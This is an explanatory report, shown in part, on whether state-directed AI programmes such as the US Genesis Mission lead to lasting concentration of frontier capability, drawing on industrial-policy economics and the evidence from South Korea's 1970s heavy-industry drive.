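# Do state-directed AI programmes produce lasting concentration of frontier capability?

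## What would count as lasting concentration of frontier capability?

A state-directed programme is a government effort that picks a technology or industry and steers money, contracts, inputs or rules towards it. Governments have promoted steel, shipbuilding, radar, moon rockets and the atomic bomb this way. How long the results last and who holds the technology afterwards are now practical questions for artificial intelligence. In November 2025 a US executive order launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that applies AI to science. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), lists "technological dominance" among its aims and compares the effort to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bomb. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI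 policy. The Genesis Mission took in 297 projects in its first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have committed another $2.5 billion in contributions such as computing time and model access, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

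### What governments actually do

Economists use a related term, industrial policy, which *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (Juhász, Lane and Rodrik, 2023) defines as government policies that "explicitly target the transformation of the structure of economic activity" for some public goal. Such policies favour some activities over others, so backing shipyards over sawmills counts, but improving schools or roads for everybody does not. On the paper's account, industrial policy always works by giving private firms and investors a reason to act differently. A secret government laboratory that builds the technology itself fits that description badly, so "state-directed programme" is the wider term.

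The instruments differ a good deal in how they affect concentration. With subsidised credit, the state lends or guarantees loans on terms that private lenders would not offer. The US Department of Energy did this for Solyndra, a solar-cell maker that failed, and for Tesla, which the loan helped to survive. Procurement makes the state a customer. In the mid-1960s the space agency NASA received 0.7 per cent of US GDP, and the government chose which technologies to back, including the lunar lander's guidance computer. State laboratories do the research on public premises. A government can also control inputs such as land, training, electricity or data, as the Genesis order does by offering approved researchers federal supercomputers and scientific datasets. None of these instruments has to favour a single firm, since a government can give all its loans and contracts to one company or spread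 them over twenty.

Secrecy and licensing law work by excluding people. Under the Genesis order, outside collaborators must comply with classification and export-control rules, and the energy secretary sets the policy on who owns and licenses the discoveries. State ownership goes further, though it comes in degrees. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that the Trump administration has taken equity stakes in private companies. Kim writes in *Why we need a TVA for AI* that some people now propose a "golden share" in AI companies. This would give a government a veto when public safety is at stake while leaving the company in private hands.

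Programmes also change their policies over time. China's shipbuilding plan for 2006 to 2010 paid new firms to enter the industry. In 2009 the government shifted from encouraging entry to consolidating the industry, and from 2013 it periodically reviewed which firms met its standards for priority support. An assessment made in 2008 would therefore have examined a policy that worked against concentration.

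### Four outcomes that come apart

"Lasting concentration" can mean at least four things. It can mean that the industry survives after state support ends, or that the country that paid for it stays ahead of other countries. It can also mean that a few organisations hold the capability, or that a few people control it, meaning they can decide in practice who gets access and what others do with it.

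Evidence that a programme built capability, or that its effects lasted, is weak evidence that it produced a lead or concentrated capability in a few firms. Shipbuilders in protected parts of North America, including the Great Lakes, where geography kept British competitors out, moved from wooden to metal ships, but there is little sign that they became competitive on world markets. The plants that the US government built during the Second World War raised local manufacturing employment for decades, but mainly because other private manufacturers set up around them, so this lasting effect is not evidence of concentration.

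People who argue about AI policy often worry about different items on this list. In October 2026, President Trump put his intelligence director in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported. Its task is to coordinate federal work so that the United States keeps leading the world, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Two critics are concerned instead with who controls the technology. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, objects to leaving so dangerous a technology in the hands of oligarchs. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes control by the state, arguing that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or public ownership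 and that the United States should refuse them. A programme could fully meet Trump's goal and still make both critics' concerns worse. Nationalisation would move power from executives to officials, but whether fewer or more people would then hold it depends on the arrangements.

### A measure for each

The effect of state support is how much larger or more productive the supported industry is each year than a comparison group without support. This is a better measure than survival, since the industry might have survived without help. Persistence is the share of that effect that remains after the support ends. If a programme leaves a region with 30,000 more factory jobs than it would otherwise have had, and the gap is 15,000 ten years after the last payment, persistence at ten years is 50 per cent. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because an effect may keep growing, and Juhász and colleagues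 find many studies in which it does so over strikingly long periods. An effect can also persist while the industry shrinks. Places that received a government-built plant in the Second World War had about 20 per cent more manufacturing employment into the twenty-first century, even as manufacturing employment declined nationally.

A country's lead is the time between the date it became the first to reach a capability and the date a second country reached it. The capability is hard to define, because a rival that matches a system on one test may still be far from operating it reliably for millions of users, and the two milestones can give quite different leads. Until the rival reaches the chosen milestone, only the minimum length of the lead is known. A given number of months also matters more in a field that moves quickly.

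The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is a standard measure of concentration among organisations. It is calculated by squaring each firm's percentage share of the market and adding the results. The index approaches zero when there are very many small firms and reaches 10,000 when there is only one. US competition authorities consider a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 and highly concentrated above 1,800, according to the Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*.

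Suppose that five AI developers hold 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent of a country's AI computing hardware. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared shares, is 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100 = 2,250. If a government then merges all five into one project, the index rises to 100² = 10,000.

| Arrangement | Shares (per cent) | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Five developers | 30, 25, 20, 15, 10 | 2,250 |
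| The two smallest merge | 30, 25, 25, 20 | 2,550 |
| The two largest merge | 55, 20, 15, 10 | 3,750 |
| One national project | 100 | 10,000 |

The middle rows follow a rule in the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* that a merger of firms with shares *a* and *b* raises the index by 2*ab*. The table doesn't show total capability. Immediately after the merger, the national project has the same machines and engineers that the five developers had before it, so total capability may not have changed even though the index has more than quadrupled. A programme could also double the country's hardware, spread it in the same proportions and leave the index at 2,250.

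The lowest possible value of the index is 10,000 divided by the number of firms, so five firms can never score below 2,000, and six can never score below 1,667. A technology that only a handful of developers can build is therefore "highly concentrated" before any government intervenes. For judging a state programme, the change in the index is more useful than the band it falls in.

The index also depends on how the market is defined. If the five developers together hold 80 per cent of the world's hardware and a single foreign rival holds the other 20, the index for the world starts at 1,840 and the merger raises it to 6,800. The merger would then create a monopoly within the country but leave two competitors worldwide. Shares of revenue or users would give different numbers. Where shares are hard to measure, the guideline lets the authorities count significant competitors instead, and for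 frontier AI that cruder count may often be the sounder measure. The guidelines date from 2023, and US enforcers kept them under the second Trump administration, as The Global Legal Post reported. *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals* (Brown, 2026) quotes a Federal Trade Commission lawyer who finds them helpful in such a volatile field.

Control has no index. One has to find out who can legally grant, refuse or withdraw access, who has the machines, passwords and staff to do it in practice, and how many people must agree before anything happens. Counting participants can give quite the wrong answer. Some 70 organisations have joined the Genesis Mission's consortium, according to FedScoop, but the order makes the energy secretary responsible for the procedures that vet and authorise users of its platform. That is broad participation with a narrow gate. (The gate stands in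 front of the government's platform only. The companies in the consortium still decide who uses their own models.)

### What would have happened anyway

Even a perfect measurement does not show that the programme caused the result. That requires knowing what would have happened without the programme, which nobody can observe directly, so economists look for a substitute.

The usual method is difference-in-differences. For example, two similar regions might each start with 100,000 factory jobs, and only one gets support. Ten years later the supported region has 150,000 jobs and the other has 120,000. The supported region gained 50,000 jobs, but 20,000 of those would presumably have come anyway, since the other region gained that many. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, 30,000 jobs. This method assumes that without the programme both regions would have followed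 the same path. Researchers can check whether the two moved together before the support began. If they did, the assumption is more believable but still not proven.

Governments make this hard because they do not choose at random. Some back industries that are about to succeed, and some prop up those in trouble. Juhász and colleagues show with a small model how badly this can mislead. Let θ, between 0 and 1, stand for the market failure that holds an industry back, *s* for the subsidy, *A* for the industry's underlying productivity and φα(*s*) for the cost of running the subsidy. Growth is then

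*g* = (1 − θ(1 − *s*))*A* − φα(*s*).

A government that cares only about growth gives more to industries with a larger θ. But subsidies cost more and more to run as they get larger, so it stops before it has closed the whole gap, and the industries with the most support still grow more slowly than the rest. A government that hands out money to its friends pays subsidies beyond the point where they help, and growth suffers. Large subsidies go with poor growth in both cases, so this pattern can't be used to distinguish a competent government from a corrupt one. Earlier studies found it even in Japan and South Korea, and many economists took it as evidence that the policies had failed.

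Natural experiments avoid part of the problem, because an outside event unrelated to an industry's prospects determines who gets support or protection. For military reasons, Napoleon's blockade of 1806 to 1813 kept British cotton goods out of some French regions more than others. The better-protected regions developed more mechanised spinning, and the industry's new geography outlasted the blockade. Kantor and Whalley's study of NASA's spending counted only technologies that the Soviet Union had defined as space technologies, so that its results would not simply reflect NASA's preference for American technologies that were already taking off. In cases where the US government could not subsidise private firms to invest during the Second World War, it built new plants outside the established manufacturing centres, so later researchers could compare places that got a plant with similar places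 that did not.

These designs measure the effect of support that lands somewhere more or less by accident. That is narrower than what policymakers want to know, because real programmes choose their targets deliberately. An opponent can reply to a good result that lobbyists will steer the next programme, and a supporter can reply to a bad one that nobody proposed handing out subsidies at random. I also would not assume the results apply elsewhere, because in Gross and Sampat's study of American wartime research, the whole long-run effect came from the 5 per cent of clusters that had been most inventive in 1930.

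Most of this work also compares places within one country, so it is weak evidence on whether the country as a whole pulled ahead of others. Arguments about whole countries still rest largely on examples. Supporters of industrial policy point to East Asia's growth, and the Cato Institute replies with Hong Kong, where income per head rose from 31 per cent of the American level in 1960 to 96 per cent in 1996 under a government that mostly left industry alone. If that description of Hong Kong is right, which some economists dispute, the example shows that fast growth is possible without a strong industrial policy, but not what South Korea would have looked like without its heavy-industry drive. The evidence on crash research programmes is weaker still, because there have been few of them and there is no comparison group. Dates and numbers of organisations are available for those programmes, but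 claims about causes rest on historical judgement.

### The AI terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date, so which models qualify changes as new ones appear. Developers train a model with software that runs very large amounts of data through a network of simple calculations and adjusts the numbers in that network, called weights, until its output improves. The trained weights are stored in a file, which the owner can guard or publish and a thief can copy. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Compute is the hardware and running time needed to train and use models. Training takes a great deal of compute, and every use of the model adds to the total.

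Frontier capability includes both building the most advanced systems and running them, and someone who has a model's weights can run it even if they could not have built it. If a government pays for a model and publishes its weights, anyone with enough hardware can run it, and the government cannot recall the copies. The ability to train the next model stays with whoever has the compute and the engineers. If a rival steals the weights from a secret project, the project could lose its lead in running advanced systems overnight while still leading in building them.

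## How can temporary state support have a lasting effect?

A subsidy lowers a firm's costs while the government pays it. If nothing else changes, the firm returns to its old costs and its old size when the payments stop. Support can have a lasting effect only if it changes something that outlasts the payments, such as what engineers know how to do or where skilled people live.

### Learning by doing

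The infant-industry argument is the oldest account of how this could happen. A new industry has high costs because it is new, and foreign firms that started earlier can undersell it. If the government keeps the industry alive for a while with subsidies or tariffs, it gains experience, its costs fall, and eventually it can compete without help. Economists call this effect learning by doing: costs fall, or quality rises, as a firm's total past production grows. They usually describe it with a learning curve:

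*c* = *c*₀ × *Q*^(−*b*)

Here *Q* is the number of units the firm has made so far, *c* is the cost of making one more, *c*₀ is the cost of the first, and *b* measures how fast the firm learns. If cost falls by 20 per cent each time *Q* doubles, *b* is about 0.32. At that rate, if the first unit costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth $64 and the eighth about $51.

If costs fall by 20 per cent with each doubling of experience, a follower with one eighth of the leader's experience is three doublings behind, and its costs are 1/0.8³, or about 1.95 times the leader's. Few firms could survive for long against a rival whose costs are about half their own. The gap is smaller in industries where firms learn more slowly. *Drive Down the Cost* (Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the cost of electric-car batteries falls by 9.2 per cent per doubling, and at that rate the same follower's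 costs would be only 34 per cent higher than the leader's.

This calculation assumes that firms learn only from their own production. In practice, knowledge also spills over to other firms. If each firm learns half as much from a unit of its rival's output as from a unit of its own, a leader that has made eight units has the equivalent of 8 + 0.5 = 8.5 units of experience. A follower that has made one unit has the equivalent of 1 + 4 = 5. The follower's costs are then (8.5/5)^0.32 times the leader's, or about 19 per cent higher.

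| What a rival's unit teaches, compared with the firm's own | Leader's experience | Follower's experience | Follower's extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 1 | 95% |
| One seventh as much | 8.14 | 2.14 | 54% |
| One third as much | 8.33 | 3.67 | 30% |
| Half as much | 8.5 | 5 | 19% |
| Just as much | 9 | 9 | 0% |

The same learning can protect or eliminate a lead, depending on how much of it spills over to rivals. Lower wages or a modest subsidy might offset a 19 per cent disadvantage, but probably not a 95 per cent one.

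Estimates for computer chips fall in the middle of the table. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, studied memory chips from 1974 to 1992 and found a learning rate of about 20 per cent. Firms learned three times as much from a unit of their own output as from a unit of another firm's. They learned as much from foreign firms as from domestic ones, which makes it harder for a government to keep the benefits of a subsidy at home. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, used data from 2004 to 2019 on factories that make chips to other companies' designs. They estimated a learning rate of about 22 per cent and found that factories learned about seven times as much from a unit of their own output as from a unit made abroad. But the rest of the world has often made more than seven times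 as much of a given type of chip as any one factory, so these factories probably learned more in total from foreign production than from their own.

The evidence for these spillovers is indirect. Goldberg and colleagues infer them largely from the fact that countries that start making a type of chip late charge lower prices on entry than the pioneers. Temporary subsidies to new factories could produce the same pattern, and they can't rule this out for China, although the pattern also appears in other late-starting countries. The estimated learning rate depends heavily on this interpretation, and drops to about 4.5 per cent when they assume that factories learn only from their own output of the same type of chip.

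Learning by doing also does not by itself justify state support, because a subsidy changes little if the firm would have paid for the learning anyway. A firm that expects its costs to fall with experience can sell cheaply at first and treat the early losses as an investment. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that chipmakers in Taiwan, mainly the market leader TSMC, typically gave up 8.6 percentage points of profit margin to gain experience faster.

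State support can make a difference if firms can't finance their early losses, or if competitors gain much of what each firm learns, because each firm then produces less than would be best for the industry. These spillovers are the classic economic reason for a subsidy. Larger spillovers strengthen the case for support but make a lasting lead less likely, because competitors, including foreign ones, share more of the benefit.

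### Firms that cannot borrow enough to learn

*The Long-Term Effects of Industrial Policy* (Choi and Levchenko, 2021) builds a model around the financing problem. It studies South Korea's drive to build heavy and chemical industries between 1973 and 1979, when the government guaranteed foreign loans to firms it had chosen. The subsidised firms kept growing faster than unsubsidised ones for 30 years after the support ended.

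The model has two periods, each of ten years or more. A firm's productivity in the second period depends on how much it produced in the first:

*A*₂ = *φ*₂ × *q*₁^*ξ*

Here *q*₁ is first-period output, *ξ* is the strength of learning, and *φ*₂ covers everything else that affects productivity. All the learning stays inside the firm. A firm with unlimited credit would cut its prices and produce more in the first period than its immediate profits justify, because the learning would make it more productive later. But firms in the model have to borrow to pay for workers and materials before they can sell anything, and lenders limit how much they will advance. A firm that has reached its borrowing limit produces too little to learn as much as would be profitable.

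Suppose lenders will advance a firm $80 million. Without a subsidy, the firm can buy $80 million of inputs. If the government pays 20 per cent of the bill, the same loan covers the firm's share of $100 million of inputs, and output rises by 25 per cent, assuming wages and prices stay the same. With an invented value of 0.3 for *ξ*, productivity in the second period is 1.25^0.3 times, or about 1.07 times, what it would have been. The firm keeps that 7 per cent gain after the subsidy ends, but would keep no gain if *ξ* were zero.

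The assumption that firms face a borrowing limit is reasonable for South Korea in the 1970s. The state controlled the commercial banks, and many firms had to borrow from unofficial lenders at 30 to 40 per cent a year, while inflation averaged 14.5 per cent. The guaranteed foreign loans cost about 1 per cent after inflation. The assumption is much less reasonable where investors are eager to fund an industry's losses. A well-financed firm would still learn something from extra subsidised production, but it would already have funded most of the worthwhile learning itself.

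If this mechanism explains lasting effects, those effects should be largest among firms that were short of credit and in work that takes long practice. The supported firms should also be more productive years later, not just bigger. The model is much less informative about whether a country would stay ahead of others, because it takes foreign prices as given and foreign firms never respond to the subsidy. It also has only two periods, so it can't be used to distinguish an advantage that lasts fifteen years from one that lasts fifty.

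### Lock-in

Buyers' choices can also make the effects of temporary support last. Lock-in occurs when an early choice of technology or supplier persists because switching has become costly. The standard model comes from W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). It shows how chance events can lock an economy into one technology when technologies have increasing returns, meaning that each improves as more people adopt it.

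An earlier version, Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), sets out the steps. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and each chooses once. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but they also care how many people have already chosen each. For a buyer who prefers A, the value of A is *a* + *r* × *n*ᴀ and the value of B is *b* + *r* × *n*ʙ, where *a* is larger than *b*, *n*ᴀ and *n*ʙ are the numbers of earlier adopters, and *r* is the value that each adopter adds. This buyer will choose B if

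*n*ʙ − *n*ᴀ > (*a* − *b*)/*r*.

The same reasoning applies in reverse to buyers who prefer B. Suppose buyers value the technology they naturally prefer by an extra 5 points, and each earlier adopter adds 1 point to a technology's value. While the technologies are within five adopters of each other, buyers follow their own taste, and the gap moves up and down at random. Once one technology is six ahead, everybody chooses it and its lead keeps growing. With an unlimited supply of buyers, this is certain to happen eventually, but nobody can know in advance which technology will win, and it may not be the better one.

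A government can change the odds with a few purchases if it acts early. In this example, each technology starts with a 50 per cent chance of winning. If the government buys three units of A before anyone else has chosen, A's chance rises to 75 per cent, and if it buys six, A is certain to win. But if B is already 20 units ahead, buying three units of A only cuts B's lead to 17, and private buyers keep choosing B. The government would have to buy 15 units at once before any private buyer chose A again.

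If temporary support works through lock-in, its timing should matter more than its size, and its effect should grow after the support ends. Historians of technology often cite light-water nuclear reactors, which the US Navy backed early, as an example.

But the winner in this model is a technology, and Arthur assumes that both technologies are openly available, so twenty firms in ten countries could all make the winning design. A firm gains control through lock-in only if it also owns the design or has know-how that others lack. Ownership can also weaken lock-in, because the owner of a losing technology has a reason to pay people to switch. Arthur's assumptions exclude such payments. And if the benefits of wider adoption eventually run out, both technologies may survive.

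### Skilled people and suppliers in one place

Agglomeration, the gathering of skilled people and suppliers in one place, can keep an industry there after the original reason for its location has disappeared. Workers with a rare skill prefer to live near several possible employers, and employers prefer to be near them. Specialised suppliers set up where they have enough customers, which makes the place more attractive to the next factory.

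Temporary support can have a lasting effect when businesses need help only to get started. Juhász and colleagues describe cases in which two businesses would each be profitable if the other existed, but neither is profitable alone. For example, a factory might earn $10 million a year with a specialist supplier nearby and lose $5 million without one, while the supplier might earn $4 million with the factory there and lose $3 million otherwise, so neither wants to invest first. A government could cover the factory's losses until the supplier arrives, after which both would stay without help. The government might not have to spend anything, because a guarantee against losses could persuade both to invest, and then neither would have a loss to claim.

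If agglomeration is the cause, the lasting effect should stay in the region even after the government-funded plant closes, and it should be largest where other firms and suppliers moved in. The direction of causation can be hard to establish, though. Taiwan's chip industry gave people a reason to acquire technical skills, but Taiwan had also invested heavily in education beforehand to make the industry possible. Agglomeration can also keep a region ahead while making its industry less concentrated, because new firms can hire from established ones.

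### What wears an advantage away

Imitation can happen without spying because chip factories in different countries share customers and equipment suppliers. If TSMC works with ASML, a Dutch company that makes chipmaking machines, to improve a production step, ASML's other customers may benefit. But companies and governments can also withhold technology. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology, and they think poorer access to it helps explain why China has struggled to reach the frontier. If imitation ends leads, leads should be shorter where rivals share suppliers and customers, and longer where a government can cut rivals off.

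People also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, including things nobody has written down. Goldberg and colleagues list the recruitment of foreign engineers among the possible causes of the spillovers they found, though their data can't separate it from the others. Hiring has limits as a way to catch up, because some of what a factory learns while developing a process is specific to that factory and is lost when the process moves elsewhere, according to *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*. If staff movement matters most, a rival should improve soon after it hires experienced people, and mainly in the work they used to do.

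A new technical generation can make old experience worthless. If nothing carries over, even a leader with eight times the follower's experience loses that advantage when the next generation starts. Irwin and Klenow found that little experience carried over between generations of one kind of memory chip, while *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (Gruber 1998) found that a lot did for another kind. Goldberg and colleagues also find that experience with one type of chip helps a factory make others. How much carries over seems to depend on the product, even within one industry. AI systems that help develop their successors would be an unusually strong form of carry-over. Leads should survive the start of a new generation if experience carries over, and change hands if it does not.

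Protection can also weaken a firm's reasons to improve. The learning-curve formula assumes that learning follows automatically from production, but *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that chipmakers' costs fell because of deliberate efforts to reduce defects. A firm with guaranteed sales may produce a great deal while making little such effort. It may also find lobbying for more support easier than becoming competitive. Juhász and colleagues argue that governments don't need to pick winners consistently, but do need to be able to stop supporting losers. On that view, support should have longer-lasting effects if it depends on a firm's performance.

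Finally, a rival government can cover the follower's losses while it gains experience. Suppose the leader has made eight units and the follower one, with no spillovers. If the government covers the follower's losses until each firm has made eight more, their totals are 16 and 9, and the cost gap falls from 95 to 20 per cent. China did something similar for its battery makers by limiting electric-car subsidies to cars with domestically made batteries. According to Stanford SCCEI's research brief *It's Not Just Subsidies*, the Chinese companies CATL and BYD scaled up quickly and cut their costs faster than Panasonic and Samsung. Barwick and colleagues find that Chinese consumers and foreign suppliers bore the cost, and that the rule would have made China worse off overall if it had come five years later.

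If other governments' counter-programmes determine how long a lead lasts, it should last longest when no other government is both willing and able to pay for catching up. Goldberg and colleagues point out that a subsidy race between countries could raise world output and make the industry less concentrated, especially if firms learn most from their first units of production.

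## Do supported industries stay ahead after the support ends?

Economists have studied this question most closely in South Korea, where the government ran a Heavy and Chemical Industry drive from January 1973 until soon after President Park Chung-hee's assassination in October 1979. The drive is an unusually useful test because political events, rather than the industries' performance, determined when the support started and ended.

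### The South Korean drive

Park started the drive for military reasons. In 1969 President Nixon announced that America's Asian allies would have to take main responsibility for their own defence, and by early 1971 he had withdrawn about a third of the US soldiers in South Korea. North Korea had spent the 1960s building up its arms production, while the South had no arms industry. According to *Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane, 2025), poor materials hampered the South's early attempts to make weapons. Park's planners therefore chose six industries that could supply arms makers and also export: steel, non-ferrous metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals.

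The government supported the chosen industries mainly through cheap credit. Half of all domestic credit was "policy loans", which banks made to serve government objectives, at interest rates that averaged about five percentage points below those on benchmark loans. Firms in these industries could also take a five-year tax holiday or a tax credit on new machinery, and many imported their materials and equipment duty-free. The government built industrial complexes for them in the south-east. Lane finds little sign that it protected them from foreign competition more than it protected other industries.

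Park's successors abolished the special loan rates, and by 1982 the targeted industries no longer paid less tax than others. But some support continued. In 1981 the central bank set up a fund to bail out some of the supported firms. The foreign loans that the government had guaranteed ran for six years on average, so a loan signed in 1979 could still be helping a firm in 1985.

### What happened to the targeted industries

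Lane compares targeted and non-targeted manufacturing industries in each year from 1967 to 1986. Output in the two groups moved together before 1973. On average over the years after 1972, the targeted industries produced 128 per cent more than if they had only kept pace with the others. Their labour productivity, measured as value added per worker, rose 17 per cent more, and their prices ended up about 10 per cent lower relative to those of other industries. The gap in output stopped widening after the drive but was still there in 1986.

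Export success came more slowly. Lane measures it with an index of revealed comparative advantage:

index = (product's share of Korea's exports) / (product's share of world exports)

If steel makes up 6 per cent of Korea's exports and 3 per cent of the world's, the index for steel is 2. Economists treat an index above 1 as a comparative advantage. Before the drive, the targeted products averaged 0.4 and the others 1.27. Afterwards, the targeted products' chance of passing 1 rose by 10.6 percentage points more than that of other products. Much of this gain appeared only after the support ended in 1979, so an evaluation made then would have understated it.

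Other countries might have been moving into heavy industry at the same time, so Lane calculates the gap between heavy and other industries abroad and subtracts it from South Korea's. South Korea's gain remains, and it keeps growing after the drive ends.

The drive also seems to have helped industries that bought from the targeted ones. Each extra percentage point of exposure to targeted suppliers was associated with roughly 3 to 4 per cent more output. Industries that sold to the targeted ones gained little, perhaps because the targeted industries were near the start of the production chain and bought less from the rest of Korean manufacturing.

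### The firms that received the loans

Lane's data end only seven years after the drive, when some of the subsidised loans had barely run out. Choi and Levchenko follow individual firms until 2010. They digitised the reports that firms had to file on their government-approved foreign loans. Between 1973 and 1979, manufacturers signed 369 of these loan contracts, worth a total of about 17 per cent of South Korea's 1972 GDP. Only about 9 per cent of the firms in the data received any of this credit.

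The government did not choose its borrowers at random, so Choi and Levchenko make use of the drive having favoured particular places as well as particular industries. Suppose that sales in targeted industries grew by 60 per cent in the favoured places and 45 per cent elsewhere, while sales in other industries grew by 40 and 35 per cent. Sales in the favoured places then grew by 15 percentage points more in targeted industries, but only 5 points more in the others. Being in both a targeted industry and a favoured place can explain the 10-point difference. Dividing it by the difference in credit, calculated the same way, gives the effect of the credit on sales growth.

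On the most cautious estimate, doubling a firm's credit raised its sales growth by 5.5 percentage points during the drive and its immediate aftermath, and by another 8.3 points, or about 0.3 points a year, between the early 1980s and the late 2000s. The effect on sales therefore grew after the support ended. Subsidised firms also became more productive in the long run and exported more, and they did not raise their profit margins. But they were hardly more likely to survive. Between 1982 and 2010, 22.5 per cent of them closed, compared with 23.5 per cent of unsubsidised firms.

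These effects are far smaller than the ones Choi and Levchenko first publicised. In their 2021 summary, they reported that a firm with the average subsidy had 919 per cent larger sales growth between 1982 and 2009, equal to 8.6 per cent more growth a year. They also estimated that South Koreans' welfare, roughly the value of what they could consume, would have been 22 to 31 per cent lower without the drive. They put that loss at 3 to 4 per cent in their May 2024 revision and in their 2025 article in the *Journal of Monetary Economics*. The two sales figures are not directly comparable, because one describes the average subsidy and the other a doubling of credit. The welfare figures are comparable, and the estimate fell by more than four-fifths.

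The later estimates also vary considerably with the controls used, so they support a positive long-run effect much better than any particular size. When Choi and Levchenko ignore any benefit a firm got from subsidised neighbours, doubling its credit appears to add about 33 points to its long-run sales growth. Allowing for neighbours cuts that to about 10 points, and further controls cut it to 8.3, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of about 4 to 15 points.

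### French cotton under Napoleon's blockade

Réka Juhász's *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (2018) studies a natural experiment created by Napoleon's blockade, in which no official chose which firms to help. Britain had mechanised spinning first, and French spinners struggled to compete with its cheap yarn. When war closed the direct routes from Britain, traders and smugglers rerouted British goods through southern Europe. This raised the cost of getting them to northern France much more than to the south.

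Juhász compared how much spinning machinery French regions had before and after trade routes changed. The better-protected regions, mainly in the north, still had more mechanised spinning decades after the wars. They also produced more industrial value per person into the second half of the nineteenth century, though this wider advantage did not last beyond then. A few years of protection therefore influenced where an industry was located for decades, but not permanently.

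France kept barriers against British cotton goods long after 1815, so the study is better evidence that an industry stays where it first grows than that it can survive open competition. The Korean exporters faced a harder test because their foreign customers could buy from other suppliers.

### Capital in the wrong plants

Kim, Lee and Shin (2021), in *The Plant-Level View of an Industrial Policy*, accept that the Korean drive raised output and labour productivity, and that most of these gains remained long after 1979. They dispute that it made the targeted industries more efficient. Labour productivity can rise simply because each worker has more machinery, so they also examine total factor productivity, which compares output with all the labour and capital used. They find that it rose in individual plants but not in the targeted industries and regions as a whole, compared with other industries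 elsewhere.

An industry's average productivity can fall even when every plant improves, if production shifts towards weaker plants. Suppose two plants have productivity of 100 and 60 and each makes half of the industry's output, so the average is 80. Both then improve by 10 per cent, to 110 and 66, but the weaker plant's share of output rises to four-fifths. The average falls to about 75.

Kim and colleagues detect the problem from how much revenue each plant earns from its inputs. If another $100,000 of machinery would earn $20,000 a year in one plant and $5,000 in another, moving machinery from the second plant to the first would raise total output. A wide spread between plants suggests that many such opportunities are being missed. Between 1968 and 1980 the spread, measured by its variance, grew by 34 per cent in the targeted industries and regions and shrank by 24 per cent in the others.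 They calculate that total factor productivity in the targeted group would have been about 40 per cent higher in 1980 without this relative deterioration.

Production also became more concentrated. The top tenth of plants' share of value added rose from 65 per cent in 1968 to 93 per cent in 1978 in the targeted industries and regions, but stayed at around 82 per cent elsewhere. These figures count plants, so they understate concentration among owners if one business group owned several of the largest plants. Kim and colleagues suspect that favours to South Korea's conglomerates, and subsidies within them, explain some of the waste.

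Choi and Levchenko's simulation uses actual Korean firms and the loans each received, so it includes the losses from lending to the wrong firms, and it still shows a net benefit from the drive. That result depends on their estimate of how much firms learned from extra production and on their assumption that every manufacturer was short of credit. Some of the waste was temporary. After 1979, the new government began to undo excess investment, often by forcing companies to merge, and the spread between plants narrowed, though it remained wider than before the drive.

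The spread may also exaggerate the waste, because the method counts every unexplained difference between plants as misallocation. A new steelworks that has not yet reached full output would look like a bad investment, and young plants accounted for most of the spread in 1980. *The Plant-Level View of Korea's Growth Miracle and Slowdown* (Lee and Shin, 2023) finds that misallocation across all Korean manufacturing fell modestly until 1983 and then rose substantially, even though the growth miracle lasted until 2000 by its dating. The measure is evidently a poor guide to how fast an economy will grow.

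Lane also reports more favourable productivity results than Kim and colleagues. He finds that plants in targeted industries were up to 6 per cent more productive than others in the 1980s, and that the industries' total productivity drifted upwards. The studies use different comparison groups, and neither has good data on capital for most of the 1970s. In both, the targeted industries became much larger and stayed larger. It remains unclear whether they also came to use labour and capital better.

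### Would the industries have grown anyway?

Foreign lenders did not expect heavy industry to succeed in South Korea. The World Bank helped block an early steel mill in 1969 because it thought South Korea had no comparative advantage in steel, and the International Monetary Fund and several European governments refused to finance similar projects. Lane also finds that the targeted industries were not pulling ahead before 1973.

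However, South Korea's planners studied what Japan had done in the 1950s and 1960s and looked for industries within the country's technical reach. Lane acknowledges that they may have picked the industries most likely to respond to support. His estimates still describe what the drive did for those industries, provided that they would have kept pace with other industries without it.

Choi and Levchenko run a similar check on firms' sales between 1970 and 1973, before the loans. A simple comparison shows no sign that future borrowers were already growing faster. But the version that matches their main method, with all the controls included, has a confidence interval with no upper or lower limit, so it could not have ruled out even a very large earlier difference. In another, more reassuring test, firms that were in a targeted industry and a favoured place but received no credit did not grow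 significantly faster than others. If something else about those places had been driving the results, these firms should have benefited too.

### Effects on everyone else

The drive may also have taken money away from other industries. This would make the drive look more effective than it was, because Lane measures the gap between the targeted industries and the others. If the targeted industries grew by 50 per cent and the others by 30, the gap is 20 points. But if the others would have grown by 40 per cent without the drive, half of that gap comes from the drive slowing their growth.

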